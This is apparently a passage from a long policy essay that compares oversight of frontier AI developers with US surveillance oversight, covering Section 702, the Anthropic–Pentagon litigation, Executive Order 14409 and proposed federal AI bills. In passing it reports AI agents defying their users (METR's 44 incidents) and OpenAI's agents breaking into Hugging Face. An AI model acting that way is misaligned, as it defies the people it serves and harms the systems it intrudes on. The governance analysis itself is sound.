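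An overseer could easily come to focus on the duties that are simplest to check, which is Schlanger's criticism applied to AI. A company might run every promised test on time and still release a model that it should have held back. The problem could be worse than at the FBI, because the surveillance court reviews the FBI's rules every year and can reject them. In February 2025, the court refused to let agencies use Section 702 against drug trafficking until they had written a stricter standard for Americans' information into their procedures. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that promises only "appropriate" testing can hardly break that promise. CSET therefore wants companies to publish enough of their test results and other evidence for outside experts to judge for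 themselves.

European law makes the two kinds of oversight more alike. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and an inspector can find out whether an employer has used one. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants, an investigator can count the rejections and look for discrimination by age or sex. These decisions have already affected particular people, so random sampling works as well as it does for FBI searches.

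Surveillance law also relies on forecasts. An FBI search is lawful only if it is "reasonably likely" to find foreign intelligence, and the agent cannot know beforehand whether it will. Reviewers judge the agent by whether specific facts supported that expectation, not by whether the search found anything. An AI overseer could treat a developer's risk assessment the same way. It could require the company to write down before release why it considers the model safe enough, then check whether the evidence supported that belief. This is easier than predicting a catastrophe independently. But the Justice Department's reviewers know what good grounds look like because they have read thousands of similar searches, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to check a developer's reasoning against.

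*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that no other form of regulation can reduce the dangers of frontier AI while preserving its benefits, so governments should appoint supervisors with powers to gather information and considerable discretion over how to act. It accepts that giving public servants so much discretion is risky, and recommends it only where nothing else works. Discretion suits a task that depends so heavily on judgement, but it also makes a supervisor's mistakes harder to correct. A company that thinks a supervisor has overestimated its model cannot prove the model incapable, because even a thousand failed attempts would not rule out a later success.

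## How ties between AI firms and the state reduce the differences

An intelligence agency is part of the government that oversees it. Congress funds it, and the President can order it to stop what it is doing. In January 2014 President Obama told the NSA to trace telephone contacts two steps from a suspicious number instead of three, and to get a judge's approval for each number it searched. The NSA could not have sued to stop him, whereas a frontier AI developer can criticise the government, lobby Congress and ask a court to strike down an order it considers unlawful.

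AI developers' independence from the state makes them harder for an overseer to control, but many of the outside checks on them also depend on it. Customers can test a product because the company sells it openly, and staff can speak about their work because it is not classified. Both checks weaken as developers do more secret work for the government and give it more say over what they release.

### Anthropic's suits against the Defense Department

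American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that it had three days to agree or he would declare it a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans.

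Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March while the case continued, and the government appealed a week later, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the other court. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government had offered only a four-page memorandum as justification and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to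 respond first, though the department could still choose a different supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued the Pentagon's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

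The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to that argument. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

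Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Lin and Katsas may both have a point about the risk. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but the company could change the next version during training. Lin looked for evidence that it would do so and found very little. For Katsas, a reasonable fear of such a change was enough. A company that sues over national security can lose because of how much the judges defer to the government. Such deference also helped defeat the plaintiffs in *Clapper*.

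Even so, the suits revealed a lot, including emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a senior defence official, and threats Hegseth made in a private meeting. The public seldom sees anything comparable when an intelligence agency argues with the White House.

### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

A company can write its own bill, whereas intelligence agencies normally ask Congress for new powers through an administration that can overrule them. On 16 October, Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. Politico published the draft's text.

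Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that independent evaluators would register with Commerce and could take payment from the developers they check, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

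*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's version has better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But it has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

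Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. That seems plausible, since the administration had cut Anthropic off from federal work in February and forced its newest models offline in June. Requiring the government to convince a judge would be a reasonable protection against such treatment. But the Commerce Department would have to prove an imminent danger, which capability evaluations can rarely do before anything has gone wrong, so the rule would also protect a company whose model really was dangerous.

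Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

### Executive Order 14409

Congress has not passed either bill, and the federal government's main process for reviewing frontier models comes from an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409, which sets out the following steps:

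1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist hacking.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
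5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

This makes the NSA an overseer of AI developers. The Commerce Department, which runs the government's specialist testing centre, has only a consulting role. The order also requires confidentiality and non-disclosure terms when the government receives a model. These terms protect the developer's trade secrets but limit what outsiders learn.

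The process is voluntary on paper. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue the government simply for breaking the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up an extensive system for reviewing models before release.

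*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that companies cooperate because they expect to be worse off if they resist. In the two months after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks, and roughly 100 organisations got early access to frontier models. The government published no criteria for choosing these organisations. De Mooy points out that researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups have little chance of negotiating early access.

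### The 19-day shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed what could happen to a company that resisted. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the licence requirement also applied to foreigners living there.

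Anthropic turned both models off for all customers that night. The company said the government had not told it the specific security concern (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). But the government did not publish it, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relied partly on Anthropic's description. By the end of June, Commerce had approved release to certain trusted partners. De Mooy puts the whole shutdown at 19 days.

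The government may have had a good reason. The power to stop a dangerous model within hours, which California's regulators lack, might have been useful a month later, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. But nobody outside the government could judge whether this shutdown was justified. Competitors did not know which abilities would bring them a similar letter, or Anthropic's customers how long they would have to wait. Because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, people could reasonably suspect that it was punishing the company. Published criteria would have helped to show whether that suspicion was correct.

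Anthropic would also have had trouble challenging the letter in court. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

Export controls are a poor tool for reducing the risks of internal deployment. The letter restricted foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American employees could apparently have kept using both models for research.

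### The suit over the testing framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on 1 August and kept it secret. Six days later, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four federal bodies for the text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms of their participation, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products.

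Protect Democracy wanted the records quickly. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says their value "is measured in weeks", because new models were already passing through the review. Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for a related programme, GOLD EAGLE.

The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything was redacted except the names of some officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement on documents later in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director has since refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

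The Freedom of Information Act covers files that the government keeps about a company, but it lets agencies withhold classified information, confidential business information and many internal discussions. A government review could therefore make AI developers more open to the public in some respects, although a developer's test results might qualify for all three exemptions once they reach the government. Before that, the results were secret only because the company had not published them.

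Still, unlike the *Clapper* plaintiffs, Protect Democracy did not have to prove that it had been injured, because anyone whose request an agency refuses can sue under the act. The group could sue within a month of the framework's completion because the public knew the framework existed, whereas challengers to the telephone records programme had to wait for a leak.

### The federal testing centre

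The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, could have explained some of this to the public. It used to publish reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. A few days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing them, De Mooy writes. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

The centre was already weak. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April its new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

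Control of the centre has also moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report in The Information that around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to those two officials. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government.

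Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. This is possible, since a regulator achieves little if nobody in power listens to it. Critics fear that officials could tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with a developer could also press the centre for a harsh finding. If the centre published its methods and results, outside experts could look for signs of either kind of pressure.

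A testing centre can be a government body and still publish its work. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and publishes research on frontier models. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a long report on a surveillance programme while many of the underlying documents were still classified.

### Why a government might keep its tests secret

The government has good reasons to classify some of this work. Suppose the NSA knows of an unfixed flaw in widely used software and wants to test whether a new model can discover it. Publishing the test would reveal the flaw to hackers. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to do badly on them and avoid a review. And companies may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government not to reveal how it works.

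De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects to keeping the rules secret. She points out that American export controls have for decades used published limits, such as on encryption key length or processor speed, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out whether it needed a licence without knowing how the government would test its product.

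An equivalent limit for AI is harder to write. Governments have often based limits on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer knows in advance. But De Mooy acknowledges that developers can make a model more dangerous after training without using much more computation. She therefore treats a published number as a first filter, which officials would combine with tests of dangerous abilities.

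She also wants the government to give written reasons when it restricts a model, let developers appeal to another authority, and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took. None of these measures would reveal how to build a cyberweapon. Her proposal to let a release go ahead automatically when the review period ends is more doubtful, because the models that take longest to test may be the ones that most need testing. Under her plan, though, the government could still block a release if it identified a legal power to do so.

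The telephone records programme supports her distinction between rules and technical details. The NSA had a plausible reason to hide which numbers it was searching, but much less reason to hide its interpretation of Section 215. The AI framework's criteria are more like that legal interpretation than the list of numbers.

### Telephone companies and immunity

A developer can become involved with the national security state through review, and also by helping an intelligence agency with its work, as telephone companies did after the attacks of September 2001.

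In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers, accusing the company of illegally giving the NSA access to their communications (*Hepting v. AT&T*). Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a secret room in a San Francisco building, where equipment received copies of internet traffic passing through the company's network. The government joined the case and invoked the state secrets privilege, but in July Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that the government and AT&T had already disclosed so much that the existence of some kind of cooperation was not a secret.

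Because AT&T was a private company, its customers could challenge secret surveillance by suing it instead of the NSA. Congress closed this route in July 2008. The law that created Section 702 also required judges to dismiss suits against companies that had helped with the post-2001 surveillance if the Attorney General certified that certain conditions applied. It was enough, for example, that the government had assured the company in writing that the President had authorised the programme and that it was lawful, even if that assurance was wrong. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but could do so in secret.

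Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, partly because customers could still sue the government. Some did, in *Jewel v. NSA*, which ended in 2022 without a court deciding whether the surveillance was legal.

A fair argument for the immunity is that a company that receives an urgent request after a terrorist attack cannot easily check whether the President's lawyers are right, and it may refuse to help next time if customers can sue it into bankruptcy for cooperating. But the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to ask whether a request is lawful. The telephone company Qwest turned down an NSA request, and a lawyer for its former chief executive later said it did so because the government had no court order. After 2008, a company that had cooperated without asking was legally no worse off than Qwest.

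An AI developer that works for an intelligence agency may know less about what it is helping with than AT&T did. The Pentagon uses a special version of Claude, and according to Lin's ruling, Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it. A monitoring tool scores the risk of users' requests, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were only contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. If an agency had broken them, Anthropic might have found out through news reports.

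Anthropic also held a top secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. An employee who wanted to describe a danger in classified work could not do what Jacob Coxon did without risking prison. Some of a developer's staff can therefore speak freely about its commercial models while others must keep quiet about a military version of the same technology.

### What a government can change

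Several differences between AI developers and intelligence agencies would last only as long as the government did not interfere with them. The table lists what each difference depends on.

| How AI developers differ from agencies | What the difference depends on | How the government could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| They can sue the government | The Constitution and ordinary statutes | Congress could limit the statutory claims, and judges could defer more on national security |
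| People they harm can sue them | Mostly state law | Congress could grant immunity, as it did for telephone companies |
| Outsiders can test what they sell | The company's decision to release a model | The executive branch could restrict access, as it did in June 2026 |
| Most of the binding rules are public | State AI laws | Congress could override those laws and leave a secret framework in place |
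| Staff can discuss dangers openly | Free speech law, and the fact that most of the work is unclassified | Agencies could move more of the work into classified contracts |
| Staff can join a competitor | California law and the existence of several developers | Contracts could require clearances, which only some staff would get |

The executive branch can make some of these changes on its own. It did not need a vote in Congress to shut down Anthropic's models or withhold the testing framework, and a later president could publish the framework without one. Granting immunity or overriding state law takes an act of Congress, which gives opponents time to object. Free speech and due process rights are the most secure, because Congress cannot repeal them by ordinary legislation. Anthropic won in California mainly on those grounds.

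No change in secrecy law would make a failed capability evaluation easier for the NSA or METR to interpret, though the NSA may have better tasks for testing models.

Executive Order 13526 does limit classification to information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that others produced for it. A training method that a company developed with its own money does not normally qualify, however dangerous it might be. Congress could change that, as it did for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Under a comparable law for AI, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to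 Anthropic could commit a national security offence by explaining how their old team trained its models.

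## Which lessons from surveillance oversight still apply

Reformers have been trying to fix the oversight of American surveillance since the 1970s, and eight of their lessons are relevant to AI. Each applies only if the cause of the original failure also exists at AI developers. Two of the eight mostly don't meet this condition, and copying one of them could weaken AI oversight.

### Do not rely on the overseen party's own account

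Between October 2016 and June 2017, four judges of the surveillance court signed orders letting the FBI monitor Carter Page, the former Trump campaign aide. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had given the agency information about some of the Russians he was dealing with. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

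The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account differed from Steele's. The next two applications described the source as truthful and cooperative without mentioning the differences.

The judges noticed none of this, because everything they saw came from the FBI. Horowitz's team read more than a million documents, interviewed more than 100 witnesses, and found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to open the investigation. His office then audited 29 applications about other people. These contained 209 errors, although the Justice Department considered only four of them material. Relying on the FBI's account was therefore a general weakness, not only a problem in a politically charged case.

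The same cause is present at AI developers, which write their own incident reports and risk assessments. The policy writer Leicht complains that lawmakers who write to a developer get answers that its employees soon disavow. AI overseers have one advantage over the surveillance court because they can sometimes test the model themselves, but a test cannot show who decided to ignore a warning or why.

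To do that, an overseer needs records made at the time. The FBI's rules required agents to keep a file of documents supporting each factual claim in an application, so Horowitz's auditors could check applications against these files. The file was missing or incomplete for at least 183 applications. Germer (2026) makes a similar criticism of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require independent audits, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*. He argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

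Overseers should still check independently rather than trust the developer. The main objection is that independent checking is slow. Horowitz's review took 21 months, and if major models appear about every 110 days, a developer could release five or six in that time. That delay is a reason to check continuously, as bank supervisors do.

### Give overseers technical staff

The NSA ran its alert list for more than two and a half years under the surveillance court's rules before the court learned of it. The court employed lawyers but nobody who could have examined the software and asked what the NSA meant by "archived" data, and Congress's intelligence committees were no better equipped.

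AI overseers have the same shortage, and it will cost more to fix. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banks. Assigning 20 people to each of six AI developers would take 120 people. If the Commerce Department's testing centre spent its entire annual budget on their pay, each would get about $83,000, and nothing would be left for computing. Wills concedes that governments will often be unwilling to match the industry's salaries, but thinks the power to make decisions could attract some talented people.

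Leicht proposes that the government use private evaluators such as METR instead. They can hire faster, and they would keep their expertise if responsibility for AI policy moved to another department. They also get on with the developers' staff. He predicts that if the NSA put its own people in a safety team's chat channel, the team would stop posting there.

Evaluators who get on well with a company may also be reluctant to criticise it. Leicht expects them to become tougher once the government requires companies to admit them, but accepts that the social pressure would remain and that officials would have to oversee the evaluators. The government would then need fewer technical staff of its own, but it would still need some.

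Regulators overseeing AI developers still need technical experts, although the immature science of AI evaluation may limit what those experts can add. Experts may also fail to understand the whole system, as all of the NSA's many engineers did. But an expert can at least tell a regulator how little a failed test proves, which a lawyer reading the developer's summary may not realise.

### Let someone argue the other side

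The surveillance court accepted a weak reading of Section 215 after hearing only the government's lawyers. In 2015 Congress told the court to choose at least five outside advisers and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court decides that an adviser would be inappropriate.

The advisers have influenced court rulings. In 2018 they argued that FBI staff should write down, before reading the results, why they expected a search for an American's messages to find foreign intelligence. Judge James Boasberg largely agreed, and a higher court upheld part of his ruling the next year. But no adviser took part in the Carter Page applications, which contained factual errors and omissions. An adviser who had seen only the FBI's application would probably have missed them too.

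A defence lawyer with a client to protect can go further. The surveillance court had approved the FBI's warrantless searches year after year, but in February 2025, in the criminal case *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge ruled that the government needs a warrant for each search using an American's details, unless an established exception applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, this was the first court to reach that conclusion. The case has since gone back to the appeals court.

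One-sided hearings are a danger in AI regulation too. The surveillance court heard from the government but not from the people under surveillance. In AI regulation, the missing side will be the public exposed to the risk, while the developer will have good lawyers to make its case to the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify restricting its model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. There would be no hearing if the Secretary decided not to restrict a dangerous model.

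The lesson therefore still applies, with changes. A regulator could appoint someone with access to the confidential evidence to argue against releasing a model, and then respond to the arguments in writing. Doing this for every release would cause delays and mean that companies always faced someone whose job was to oppose them, so it would make most sense for close calls, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

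### Protect insiders

Thomas Drake raised his concerns through the NSA's lawful channels before he spoke to a reporter, and prosecutors still charged him. Those channels led mostly to people who already knew about the agency's programmes or had little power to stop them.

Like intelligence staff, AI employees have internal complaints handled by managers with a stake in the answer. But they seldom risk prison by going public, so copying the rules for intelligence staff would not help them much. They need protection when they report a danger that breaks no law, and when they give evidence to an outside evaluator.

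The lesson that insiders need a law protecting them still applies to AI, with some changes. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke out without one, but legal protection matters more to someone who wants to hand a regulator test results than to someone giving an opinion.

### Publish aggregate statistics

Before 2013 the U.S. government published the number of surveillance applications it made each year. For 2012 it reported 212 applications for business records. Readers could not tell from that figure that a few of them covered the telephone records of most Americans, because the government counted applications, not the people affected.

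The figures have improved since the Snowden leak. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, collects the recent ones. The government estimates that it had 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, and FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. These numbers leave out searches that agents made with the unlogged filter, but they give Congress a rough idea of how often the FBI looks at Americans' messages.

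In surveillance oversight, the total number of searches is informative because each search is another intrusion. A total of AI incidents does not measure the risk of catastrophe in the same way. A developer that reports forty small incidents may be watching its models more closely than a competitor that reports none. If regulators publicly ranked developers by the number of incidents they reported, they would also reward companies for deciding that an incident did not qualify.

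Aviation offers the strongest case for counting incidents, because counts of near misses help to prevent crashes. But airlines make millions of similar flights a year, so an unusual rise stands out. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and their models change every few months. METR's 44 documented incidents show that agents sometimes defy their users, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

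Statistics could still help the public judge the overseers, for example by showing how many models the government reviewed and how long the reviews took. But they don't measure how safe a developer is.

### Publish interpretations of the rules

The government's reading of Section 215 lasted seven years while it was secret and about two more after it became public. Since 2015, the law has required the executive branch to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions as far as it can, with redactions if necessary.

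One opinion from 2026 shows how weak that duty is without a deadline. On 17 March the court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance and ordered changes to the agencies' filter tools. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for limits on surveillance, said the government was abusing Section 702 under a "secret interpretation". On 30 April he agreed to support a short extension of the law. In return, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee signed a letter saying they expected the opinion to be released within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported that the opinion was still unpublished.

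AI regulation, like surveillance law, could come to depend on secret rules. The federal testing framework is already secret. The state laws are public, but a regulator may first decide what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk" in a private exchange with one developer. Other companies would not know about that interpretation, and critics could not challenge it.

The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on this point. It would require the Commerce Department to consult the public on three sets of rules, including the minimum contents of a safety framework. But an emergency order against a model would go to Congress, and Trahan's summary mentions no duty to publish it.

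A regulator can explain what its tests are for while keeping the questions secret. Some officials will object that a company that knows exactly what is prohibited can stop just short of it, but taxpayers do the same, and governments publish tax law anyway. The lesson still applies, and any AI law that adopts it should include a deadline.

### Make powers expire

Legislators often grant surveillance powers in an emergency, and the powers then stay in force because repealing them takes a majority vote. With an expiry clause, the agency loses the power unless Congress votes to renew it, so the power's supporters have to find the votes and reformers can ask for concessions in return for theirs.

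Section 215 also had an expiry date. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011 without changing bulk collection, which most members could not discuss in public and some did not know about. It ended bulk collection in June 2015, when the section was expiring again and the programme was widely known. Reformers needed public knowledge of the programme as well as the opportunity that expiry gave them.

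Section 702 has had an expiry date since Congress created it in 2008. Congress has generally changed it when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The 2024 renewal made the FBI's approval rules part of the law. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House by a vote of 212 to 212.

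#### The 2026 renewal

The 2024 law ran until 20 April 2026. The White House wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes, but Republicans concerned about privacy helped defeat both that proposal and a five-year version. Congress passed one short extension and then, on 30 April, a second of 45 days, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111.

The day before, the House had passed a longer extension with limited reforms. The bill would have required lawyers to approve targeted reviews of Americans' information, and staff who deliberately misused the system could have gone to prison for up to five years. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) explains that the bill had no chance in the Senate because Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

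As the June deadline approached, *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) urged Congress to add a warrant requirement to Section 702 or let it lapse. Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the President's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats close to the agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was the President's choice, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass. On either account, the law expired on 12 June mainly because of a dispute over something other than the law itself.

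Surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, which supports a warrant requirement, calculates that the agencies can therefore continue surveillance until March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate before then risk fines of $250,000 a day.

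After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. With nearly 350,000 targets, most of the programme would probably have to stop. On 6 June, before the law lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for alternatives and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could weaken the reformers' position, since the programme would no longer need Congress's approval to continue.

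In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The intelligence chiefs asked the outgoing Congress to restore Section 702, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the aim was to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, as warning that the next Congress would pass a "very different 702". Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 18 November negotiators had still not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

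So far the reformers have obtained delays, offers of modest changes and a promise of publication that the government has not kept, but no warrant requirement. Still, Himes's hurry suggests he thinks they have some leverage.

#### Why expiry works the other way for a safety law

If Congress required developers to accept outside audits for five years, the audits would then stop unless Congress renewed the law. Developers could wait for it to expire, while supporters of the audits would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the President's signature to renew it. Forty-one senators could block renewal, or demand weaker audits in exchange for it.

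Who gains leverage depends on what expires.

| What expires | Who loses if Congress or the regulator does nothing | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's surveillance power | The agency | Privacy reformers |
| A law that restrains developers | The public | Developers |
| A developer's permission to train or release models | The developer | The regulator |
| A federal freeze on state AI laws | Developers | States and safety advocates |
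| A government order restricting a model | The government | The developer |

Congress has considered a freeze of this kind. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill released on 4 June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A developer would have to return to Congress to renew the freeze, much as the NSA does. But if the audits expired on the same day, each side would have something to lose, so the expiry date would not clearly favour either.

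Wills suggests the legal basis for a permission system. Congress would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. A regulator could then grant permission for two or three years at a time, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards still worked to renew it. Delay would therefore hurt the developer instead of the public. The prohibition itself would have to be permanent, because if it expired along with the permission, developers could train such models without supervision.

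A serious drawback of expiring permissions is that they give the government power over companies it dislikes. The administration that cut Anthropic off from federal work in February 2026 could instead have refused to renew the company's licence. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon suggests that judges may defer to the government anyway.

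Technology changes quickly, so a permanent AI law could become outdated. Requiring regular reviews is a less risky way to deal with this than setting an expiry date, because the old rules stay in force if a review is late. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require officials to review the rules on safety frameworks every year and the law's size thresholds every two years. But officials could only raise those thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not lower the threshold to cover them.

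The same bill does make emergency orders expire. A provisional order against a model would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger was imminent. These limits would protect a developer from an indefinite shutdown like the one Anthropic feared in June. But short deadlines do not guarantee careful renewals. The surveillance court renewed the telephone records order about every 90 days for seven years.

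The lesson still applies to permissions to operate, and to the government's own powers over AI companies if the aim is to stop officials from abusing those powers. It does not apply to laws that restrain developers.

### Expect reform only after scandal

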